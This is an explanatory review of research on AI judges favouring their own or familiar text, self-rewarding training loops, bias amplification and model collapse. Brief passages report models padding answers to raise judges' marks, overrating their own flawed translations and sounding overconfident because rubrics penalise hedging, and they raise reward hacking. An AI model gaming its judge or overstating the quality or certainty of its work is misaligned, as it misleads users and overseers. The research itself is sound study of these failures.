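### Recognition, familiarity and style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discusses two explanations from earlier research for why models favour their own text. One is that they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since something else, such as general ability, could increase both.

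The other explanation is familiarity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each piece of text)

If a model gives every piece of a text a probability of 1/2, the text's perplexity is 2. If the probability is 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A model writes by picking pieces to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) says that AI judges in effect treat likely text as good text.

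If a judge favours its own writing because the style is familiar, it should also favour text by any other model that writes in a similar way. If the cause is recognition, it should favour only text it identifies as its own.

Style accounts for some of the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same attractive style. This reduced the bias from 18.7 points to 7.2 in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70-billion-parameter version. But rewriting makes a text harder to recognise and less familiar, so the result fits either explanation.

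To rule out wording as a clue, Chae and colleagues gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style, and asked them to choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. A simple program could identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

The same ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without being told its source. Seven of them gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also gave its selections high scores.

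Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. Self-preference averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges, but only 0.003 points when they excluded the two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. The evidence is fairly weak, because every selection used sentences from the same list, and familiarity would show mainly in wording. The experiment is better evidence that a model doesn't automatically favour its own ideas when someone else has put them into words.

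### What a label does

The same judges did react when Chae and colleagues told them who had made a selection. The researchers matched each judge's own selections with others it had scored about equally, then showed it each one labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own work than when they were labelled as another model's. All ten judges showed this difference. The true author made almost no difference (0.02 points). Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

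The labels also affected scores for full-length research proposals, though less. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

A model that recognised its own text might react as if it had read a label naming the author, so recognition could affect the results even in a blind test. Chae and colleagues did not check whether the judges could recognise their own text.

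### Their own text or any AI text?

All these studies compare one model's work with another's, so they can't show whether AI judges prefer AI writing to human writing. A judge could pass the test by Roytburg and colleagues and still mark down everything a person wrote.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared literature reviews written by humans and AI systems. These reviews summarise the research on a topic and suggest what to study next. The judges were 105 people with experience of writing papers on AI, who compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew well. AI systems won 208 (23%) of the 904 matches against human drafts that had a clear winner.

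Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B, and turned both sets of verdicts into ratings like those of chess players.

| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | AI judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Qwen3-235B (the judge's own model) | 836 | 923 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first out of ten authors, while the AI judge ranked them eighth. Self-preference can't explain this, since the judge rated GPT-5.2 far above its own model. The judge also ranked two models below the human drafts, so it didn't prefer all AI text to human text.

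With the human drafts left out, the judge ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts. It swapped only two neighbouring pairs, both times in favour of a Qwen system. The swaps could reflect a slight preference for its own model family, but they are weak evidence because the experts rated the systems in each pair so similarly. The judge could evidently tell good AI drafts from poor ones, but it badly underrated the human drafts.

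Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook the fluency typical of AI models for quality. Other AI judges may make the same mistake. Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on overall usefulness 75% of the time, but with the experts only 61%. The experts' verdicts were fairly consistent, agreeing with one another 86% of the time.

People can prefer AI writing too, as general readers did in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the literature reviews were written for researchers, and the researchers who judged them clearly preferred the human drafts.

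A judge may also undervalue expert work because it can't yet do such work well itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that weaker performers were weaker judges. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard.

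These scores measure how well models do the work, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models would judge it. The tests also cover few tasks. The October round had only 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### What reduces the bias?

The simplest remedy is to remove any label naming the author before the judge sees the text. This should prevent the effect that Chae and colleagues measured. A rubric can't replace this step, because their judges were following one when the labels changed their scores. But removing labels is not enough, since the judges in the other studies still showed bias without seeing names.

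Rewriting both texts in a common style goes further, and more than halved the bias of the Llama models. It suits comparisons of arguments or research ideas, but with stories and essays it would remove differences in style, which are some of what the judge should assess.

Developers can also ask the judge to reason before giving its verdict, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that longer reasoning helped more. When Roytburg and colleagues added their comparison with other models' losing answers, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly. Reasoning can expose a mistake in a calculation, but there is no such mistake to find when a judge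 prefers one style to another.

Yang and colleagues had better results when they split the verdict into parts. Their judges chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of the five won overall. In four models that strongly favoured their own answers, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, without making them noticeably worse at recognising clearly better answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 70%, so the other three improved much less. Chae and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Pombal, Rei and Martins that found self-preference in judges using rubrics.

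A developer can avoid self-preference in the strict sense by using a different model as the judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one family of models for judging, but warns that some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping text. Changing the judge also does little to correct a taste that many models share, such as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with examples of expert judgement. Before each comparison, they showed Qwen3-235B a few earlier comparisons of drafts with a similar structure or topic, along with the experts' verdicts. They also showed it suggestions for future research from human drafts. The correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Randomly chosen examples helped less.

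This makes the judge more like a particular group of experts, including any habits they share. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a judge could favour familiar structures and fashionable topics, and so discourage unusual but valuable reviews.

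## Can a model improve its writing by judging its own drafts?

Expert verdicts are expensive, and a developer training one of the strongest models may have no better model to use as a judge. The cheapest alternative is to have the model judge its own drafts and train on the results. Because the model wrote all the drafts, a preference for its own work gives none of them an advantage. But it may still overrate a style it often uses or overlook a mistake it made.

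### Is choosing easier than writing?

Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. A writer has to find a good story among the enormous number of possible ones, while a reader only has to compare the stories at hand. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that this difference in difficulty is especially large in creative writing, because a story should be new as well as good, and finding something new takes more searching.

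This doesn't necessarily contradict Wei's view that essays are harder to check than to write. Wei was thinking of checking every statement in an essay, and choosing the better of two drafts takes much less work.

There is also some evidence that a model's writing and its judgement can change separately. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of models through successive stages of post-training. The models' stories became more predictable, but the study detected no increase in their preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. A model may therefore still give high ratings to a kind of writing that it rarely produces. But it may still be a poor judge, as some of the trained judges kept choosing the same answer position when the text was scrambled.

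### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap measures how much a model gains by choosing among its own drafts:

gap = average quality of the draft it picks from N − average quality of a single draft

According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), a model can't improve by judging its own drafts unless the drafts vary and its judgements at least partly reflect their quality. A model that always picks the most likely next word writes the same draft every time, so it has no other drafts to choose from.

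Suppose a model writes essays on the lost election. One draft in ten is good and deserves 80 out of 100, and the rest are ordinary and deserve 40, so the average is 44. The model writes two drafts at a time and picks one. In 18% of pairs, one draft is good and the other ordinary, and the model picks the good one in three quarters of those pairs. The drafts it picks average 45.8, a gap of 1.8 points.

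Motwani and colleagues show that, for two drafts, the gap is a product:

gap = average difference in quality between two drafts × the judge's skill

Skill here is the judge's chance of picking the better draft, minus one half, with each pair weighted by how much its drafts differ in quality. In the example, the drafts differ by 40 points in 18% of pairs and are equally good in the rest, so the average difference is 7.2 points. The judge's skill is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the gap is 7.2 × 0.25 = 1.8 points. If all the drafts are equally good, or the judge is guessing, the gap is zero. If the judge tends to prefer the worse draft, the gap is negative and training on its verdicts makes the writing worse.

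### Can selection teach a model anything new?

If a model writes well one time in ten, selecting its best drafts can make it write well more often, even if it can't learn anything from itself that it doesn't already know.

Suppose that each round of training makes the model write good drafts as often as they appeared among its picks in the round before. If the judge stays equally accurate, the example develops like this:

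| Rounds of training | Good drafts (%) | Average quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 44.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 21 | 48.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 51 | 60.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 95 | 78.0 | 0.9 |

The model eventually writes good drafts nearly every time, without being shown an example. The gap in quality between the drafts it chooses and its average draft grows at first, as good drafts become common enough to choose, and then shrinks as nearly all its drafts become good.

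The objection is still partly right. The average in this example can never pass 80, because the model never writes anything better for the judge to choose. Choosing among drafts also can't supply an election result the model has never come across.

Real writing is less limited than the example because a story combines many choices. Suppose an excellent story needs ten good choices, and a model makes each of them 70% of the time, independently of the others. It makes all ten in about 3% of its stories. If training raises the rate for each choice to 95%, it makes all ten in about 60%. The model then regularly writes excellent stories, which it rarely did before, and some of the combinations may be new.

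Whether a model improves by judging its own drafts depends heavily on what the judge rewards. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward for a draft is the log probability that the model itself assigns to it, which makes likely drafts still more likely. This can work well in mathematics, where a model's most common answer is often correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has a model answer each problem many times and takes a majority vote. On three of its test sets, the vote was right more often than a single attempt. Essays can't be put to the same kind of vote, because two almost never match word for word. Rewarding likely drafts can also favour clichés, since the likeliest story is often one.

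### The self-rewarding loop

The best-known early attempt at self-judging used explicit marks instead of probabilities. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a fixed judge could limit how good a model becomes, so they used one model as both writer and judge and let it improve at both.

The researchers first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. A model wrote the marking examples, and they kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had.

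In each round, a separate model wrote new requests, and the model in training wrote four answers to each, then marked every answer out of 5, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged three sets of marks, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on about 4,000 pairs using direct preference optimisation. The new model then wrote and marked the answers for the next round, which used about 7,000 pairs.

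In GPT-4's comparisons on 256 requests, the model after one round of self-judging beat the starting model 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7% of the time, with ties in the rest. The second round brought a similar gain. In blind comparisons on 50 requests, the researchers also preferred the later versions by larger margins. The bad answers mattered, since training only on the good ones did not help.

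The judge improved too, but mostly from training on marking examples that Yuan and colleagues had checked against human rankings. Those examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-judging then raised it to 81.7%. The test had only 541 examples, so some of the last three points may be due to luck.

The average answer also more than doubled in length over the two rounds. AI judges often reward length, so padding may have improved both the model's own marks and GPT-4's verdicts. The model improved little in mathematics, and its score on a set of school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off and did not test whether more rounds would lead to reward hacking.

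*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution. It also describes an earlier extension in which a model judges its own judgements. But a model that overrates ornate prose could easily make the same mistake when it checks its judgements.

### Self-critique in a released model

The Chinese company Moonshot used self-judging to train K2, a model it released to the public. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2 writes several answers to a request and then compares them in pairs using rubrics. Moonshot first used collections of recorded preferences to teach K2 to judge.

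Some of the rubrics describe good answers, for example as clear, relevant and free of flattery. Others ban opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer is good. Jia and colleagues saw one of their models do the latter. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request. K2 can weigh most rubrics against its own judgement of what is good.

Moonshot kept updating the critic during training. It trained the critic on K2's results from tasks that rules could mark, such as mathematics and code. The hope is that learning to recognise a correct proof also makes the critic better at judging an essay. This seems plausible for an essay's logic, but less so for its style.

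K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons on the benchmark Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.8%) and Claude Opus 4 (68.5%). An AI judge decided those comparisons, but K2 also came fifth overall in a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. K2 was a good model for mid-2025, but these results don't show how much self-critique contributed, because Moonshot did not publish a comparison with a version trained without it.

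Moonshot also warns that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because its rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer. This is a serious fault in political analysis, where the most accurate forecast may be a 60% probability.

*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends this approach to coding, search and the design of documents and other products. The judges now assess qualities such as whether the output has the right level of detail and how it looks. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model can't succeed by exploiting just one. It calls the judges "generative reward models" but doesn't say whether K2.5 is one of them, so the model may no longer be judging its own work, strictly speaking.

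### One criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues ran a much clearer test of self-judging, because they trained small models several ways and compared the results. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to follow instructions.

To check that the gap exists, they first had Qwen3-4B write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair, and choose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with others for the same prompt. The chosen story won more than half the time even when Qwen3-4B had only two to choose from, and its advantage grew with the number of stories. The advantage was larger for Qwen3-8B.

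During training, the judge is a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.

Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. The researchers add another every 100 steps, in this order: plot, character, tension, "show, don't tell", emotion, subtlety of theme, pacing, atmosphere, dialogue, opening and ending, voice, and originality. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

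At step 350, for example, tension counts for 1/2, and the prompt, plot and character count for 1/6 each. Suppose a story beats six of its seven rivals on tension, four on following the prompt, three on plot and two on character. Its reward is

1/2 × 6/7 + 1/6 × (4/7 + 3/7 + 2/7) = 0.64

The average reward in a group is always 0.5, because every win for one story is a loss for another. The story's advantage is therefore 0.14, and training makes the model more likely to write stories like it. Because the average is fixed, a draft always gains by being better than the others. Marks out of ten can all drift up to ten as the model learns what its judge scores highly, which would leave no such gain.

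Judging criteria separately also gives a clearer signal of what the model did well. If a judge gives a single verdict based on thirteen equally weighted criteria, a win might be due to any of them. Motwani and colleagues calculate that for closely matched stories, such a verdict contains about 1/169 as much information about one criterion as a separate verdict on that criterion would. But separate verdicts require many comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so thirteen criteria require 364 comparisons for each prompt.

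### Why the criteria have to change

The researchers first trained models for 200 steps, each on one criterion. The models kept getting better at their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories improved only until about step 100 and then declined, so the researchers chose 100 steps.

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models. A model trained only to increase atmosphere might begin by replacing flat descriptions with vivid ones, which improves most stories. After that, it can raise its score further only by adding more description, and the plot suffers. The judge may be right every time that the new story has more atmosphere, but it is a mistake to treat atmosphere as the only measure of a story's quality.

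Adding a criterion at that point shifts most of the reward to something the model has not yet overdone, while the older criteria keep enough weight to discourage it from forgetting them. A fixed schedule is crude because some qualities probably peak earlier than others. Motwani and colleagues used 50 steps for medical conversations.

### Did the stories get better?

Three professionals with experience of creative writing each judged 500 pairs of stories, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance (kappa 0.55). They also preferred the trained model's stories on each of six narrower questions, from coherence (61.5%) to creativity (66.5%). Longer stories had no significant advantage.

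Rajendhran and colleagues used a strong outside judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and got a similar result (67.5%), though their model, prompts and readers were different.

Motwani and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered. For comparison, they trained a model with Gunjal and colleagues' approach, in which the judge marks each story against the whole rubric. GPT-5.2 compared each version with the original model on two sets of prompts.

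| Training in the experiment by Motwani and colleagues | Win rate on FictionBench (%) | Win rate on Creative Writing Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marks, whole rubric from the start | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Marks, criteria added gradually | 55.7 | 61.4 |
| Comparisons, whole rubric from the start | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually (full method) | 73.9 | 69.3 |
| Full method, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 50.5 | 55.0 |

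Most of the gain in win rate came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Adding criteria gradually made no real difference to the model trained on scores, and only a small one to the model trained on comparisons. A FictionBench test uses 40 pairs of stories, and GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times, so a difference of four points could easily be luck.

The gradual schedule seems to matter more for keeping the writing varied. Motwani and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its choice of next word over many options. The full method kept 93% of the original entropy. Without the schedule, the model trained on comparisons fell to 83% within 300 steps, and the model trained on marks ended at 73%. The model trained on marks also repeated itself more and sometimes inserted stray symbols mid-sentence. Its win rate levelled off early, while the full method was still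 improving after 1,000 steps.

The order of the criteria may not matter much. On FictionBench, three random orders scored between 73.9% and 81.0%, at least as high as the planned order. On Creative Writing Bench, they ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, so either the order matters there or the scores are very noisy.

On medical conversations, by contrast, most of the gain came from adding criteria gradually, and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria are easier to check. A judge can mark fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but it has no obvious scale for how moving a story is, so comparing two stories helps it more.

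### How much does this prove?

The model had some human help, because people wrote the thirteen criteria. These contain a good deal of judgement about fiction, including "show, don't tell", the old slogan of American writing programmes. The method is cheap because it needs no human verdicts on individual stories, but a different rubric would have trained the model to write differently. The experiment doesn't test what would happen if the model had to decide for itself what makes a story good. Motwani and colleagues mention another project, EvoLM, in which a model learns to write rubrics as it trains.

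The evidence for a gap in quality between the stories Qwen picks and its average story is weaker than the evidence that training worked. The gap was measured using GPT-5.2's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. If both models overrate the same fluent style, some of the measured gap will reflect that shared bias rather than better writing. The human comparisons largely address this concern for the trained model, but nobody asked people to compare Qwen's picks with its average story. In the LitBench study, readers only slightly preferred the stories a reward model scored highest to those it scored lowest, so the gap that human readers see could be quite small.

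The measured improvement also varied between AI judges. The trained model's win rate on Creative Writing Bench was 69.3% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. When Claude marked the stories one at a time, it gave the trained model slightly lower marks than the original (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100).

Larger models gained more. The win rate over the original model rose from 54.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% with 14 billion, though a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.4%. Motwani and colleagues think this suggests the method will work even better on the most capable models. It might, since better models are usually better judges. But better models also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the differences between their drafts may be much harder to judge. Baig and colleagues found that leading models were close to chance at picking the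 research proposals that experts preferred. A model that judges this poorly would learn very little from judging its own drafts, however varied they were.

A frozen judge may also become less reliable as the writer improves. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that this can happen to reward models because the drafts become less like the text the models learned from. Updating the judge, as Yuan and colleagues and Moonshot did, avoids that problem, but a mistake in the judge can then carry over into the next judge as well as the next writer.

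Finally, the 70.5% win rate was against a small model that wrote rather poor stories. Before training, Qwen3-4B beat the 14-billion-parameter model in its family in only 1.8% of comparisons. After training it won 27.9%, a large improvement for a model that had only itself as a judge. But it still lost nearly three-quarters of its comparisons with the larger model, which had no such training. The study did not compare the model's stories with stories by human writers.

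## Do a model's biases grow when it chooses its own training data?

Professional readers preferred Qwen3-4B's stories after it had trained on its own judgements. But when a model judges drafts, the qualities it overrates also raise a draft's score. Training on the drafts it picks can therefore increase its biases as well as improve its writing, and each new round may increase them further.

### An illustration

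Suppose an AI judge scores each draft of an essay as its quality plus a bias towards ornate prose, where quality and bias are independent and normally distributed across drafts. The model writes four drafts and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. Training then moves the model's average draft to match the average of the kept drafts.

The highest of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. One round therefore adds

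gain in quality = 1.03 × (spread of quality)² / spread of scores

gain in bias = 1.03 × (spread of bias)² / spread of scores

Spread here means standard deviation, and the squared spread of the scores is the sum of the other two squared spreads.

| | Spread of quality | Spread of bias | Gain in quality | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Later round | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

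Real improvement accounts for four fifths of the rise in score in the early round, but only about a quarter in the later round. By then the drafts differ so little in quality that ornateness usually decides which one wins, even though the judge has not become any worse.

When a model chooses training data from its own drafts, a bias can grow through that choice only if the drafts differ in the feature the model prefers. A preference for particular features is therefore more dangerous in a training loop than a general preference for the model's own work, which applies to all the drafts.

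The illustration assumes that the spread of quality shrinks while the spread of bias does not. If each round only copied the selected drafts, quality would keep increasing four times as much as bias, and both gains would shrink together. That ratio changes if quality has a limit and the bias doesn't. For example, four drafts by a competent writer may all be accurate and well organised, but one can always be more ornate than the rest.

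Real training also rarely reproduces the selected average exactly, so both gains may be smaller. Quality never falls here because it is independent of bias. It would fall if ornate prose made the essays worse, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues saw when they optimized too strongly against reward models.

### A model that marks its own translations

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the selection step on translation from Yoruba, a West African language, into English. Three open models each wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence, scored them all and kept the highest-scoring one. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with a minor error taking off 1 point and a major one 5. The researchers defined bias as the model's score minus an estimate of true quality from a program that compares a translation with a human one.

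| Translations to choose from | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

When choosing from 32 translations, all three models overrated their pick more than they overrated a single translation. Random errors would also produce some of this effect, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is usually too high. The table therefore doesn't prove that the models had a consistent preference that training could strengthen. Xu and colleagues also didn't train any model on the picks, although the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites such work to support the claim that self-rewarding training amplifies self-preference.

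In another experiment, models criticised their own translations, rewrote them, and kept a new version only if they scored it higher than the old one. A human rater checked 50 examples from before the first round and after the tenth. The translations did not improve, but GPT-4's overrating of its own work rose from 8.06 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9.

One of the sentences is about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 first wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. After two rewrites, GPT-4 still described the rats as developing diabetes. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave itself a perfect 0. The rewrites did make the English more fluent, and GPT-4 may have mistaken that for accuracy.

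These models are from 2023 and early 2024. Larger size seemed to limit the growth of bias. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's bias levelled off after five rounds, while the bias of the two smaller Llama 2 models kept growing.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the scores it gave its own answers. Its answers grew longer, which is consistent with a growing bias towards length, although some of the extra text may have been useful.

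### Political lean and stereotypes over many generations

Other researchers have trained each generation of a model on text written by the previous generation, without a judge to select the text. These experiments test whether this training alone makes a bias grow.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote 1,518 articles, the next generation was trained on those, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled each article's politics. Before any of this training, 47% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 48% were centrist, so few leaned left. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7% after training on the human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation.

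When Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% of the human articles in every round, the right-leaning share was only 41.9% by the tenth generation. In a second experiment, where all the human articles came from centrist outlets, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with this remedy. Some of that rise may reflect better learning rather than growing bias, because a model that imitated the human articles perfectly would have produced close to 100% centrist articles.

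Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, got more varied results with tweets by US senators. They trained 20 generations of models with one to two billion parameters, starting each generation from a fresh model and adding new human tweets every time. They also varied how many of the human tweets were left-wing. When the human tweets leaned strongly either way, the models' lean shrank over the generations. A moderate left lean grew, and a moderate right lean became a left lean.

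A pull towards one point slightly left of centre would explain all of these results. Strongly partisan models would move back towards that point, mildly left-wing ones would move further left to it, and mildly right-wing ones would cross the centre. If so, repeated copying moves a model towards its own default rather than further in the direction it already leans. But an AI judge measured the lean, so the centre may be slightly misplaced.

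Stereotypes have also grown in some models trained on their own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on short professional biographies, then on its own continuations of them for five rounds. The gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4 on their measure, and the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. When they repeatedly trained it on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13.

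Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. Their first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed (42.1% to 42.0%). By the fifth round, that score had fallen to 32.1%. Bias didn't keep growing in a version where the model wrote new biographies from a few examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5, while the model became worse overall at recognising professions.

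### Preference leakage

Choosing a judge from a different company may not avoid these problems if the writing model has already learned from that judge's text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after a judge's tendency to overrate models trained on text by the judge or related models.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, and trained a separate copy of the small model Mistral 7B, a "student", on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of the average. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

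| Source of the student's training text (GPT-4o and Gemini) | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same requests | 19.3 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, different requests | 22.3 |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9 |
| A more distant relative of the judge | 2.8 |

Models' bias towards their own students hardly weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no such bias when compared with each other (−0.1%), so it isn't universal. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, including writing, and weakest in mathematics.

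The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small program trained to tell the three students apart succeeded 82% of the time, so the students' styles evidently differed. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges probably preferred a familiar style without recognising whose it was.

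Leakage was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the large models supplied only verdicts. Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written answers, then had each judge choose between pairs of responses and trained the students on those choices with direct preference optimisation. Training on a judge's verdicts therefore seems to pass on less of its taste than training on its writing, at least in one round. A self-judging loop has many rounds, however, and the same model supplies both the writing and the verdicts.

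### When training reduces self-preference

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on AI-written text can make a model favour its own work less. They trained versions of two sizes of Llama 3.1 on different answers to the same questions. The answers came from the model itself, from several models, or from people. Each trained version then judged pairs of news summaries by Llama, other models and people.

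In the table, 0 means no preference, and a positive score means the judge favoured Llama's summaries over the others, or AI summaries over human ones.

| Training data | Llama over others, 8B judge | Llama over others, 70B judge | AI over human, 8B judge | AI over human, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| Its own answers | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| Answers by several models | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.309 | 0.608 |
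| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 | −0.013 | 0.498 |

Self-preference fell in every case, and most with human data. This is good evidence that training a model on its own text doesn't automatically make it more partial to itself. But there was only one round and no judge selected the answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model repeatedly chooses its own training data.

Some of the fall may have less welcome explanations. After training on human answers, the smaller judge chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time, as would a judge that could no longer tell good summaries from bad. The summaries marked as Llama's came from the original model, so a trained version may have favoured them less because it no longer wrote that way. The larger judge's preference for AI summaries over human ones hardly changed unless it trained on human answers, and even then it remained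 strong.

### Bias, sameness and model collapse

A model's bias grows when its average output moves in some direction, while its diversity falls when its outputs become more alike. In the experiment on senators' tweets, neutral tweets gradually replaced the extreme ones on both sides. If equal numbers disappeared from the left and the right, the model would lose diversity without changing its average lean.

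Model collapse is a broader failure, in which a model trained on earlier models' output gradually reflects the original data less accurately. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

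When a model trains on its own output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one article in a thousand mentions a particular village, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand articles. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, in which case a model trained only on those articles can't learn that it exists. This loss comes from the limited sample, so it can happen even when the model is unbiased and no judge selects the articles.

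The standard reply is that developers can keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two methods. One replaces the training data in each generation with newly generated text, and the other adds the new text to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, replacement adds the same amount of error each time, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. With accumulation, the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. Accumulation also avoided collapse in their experiments with language and image models.

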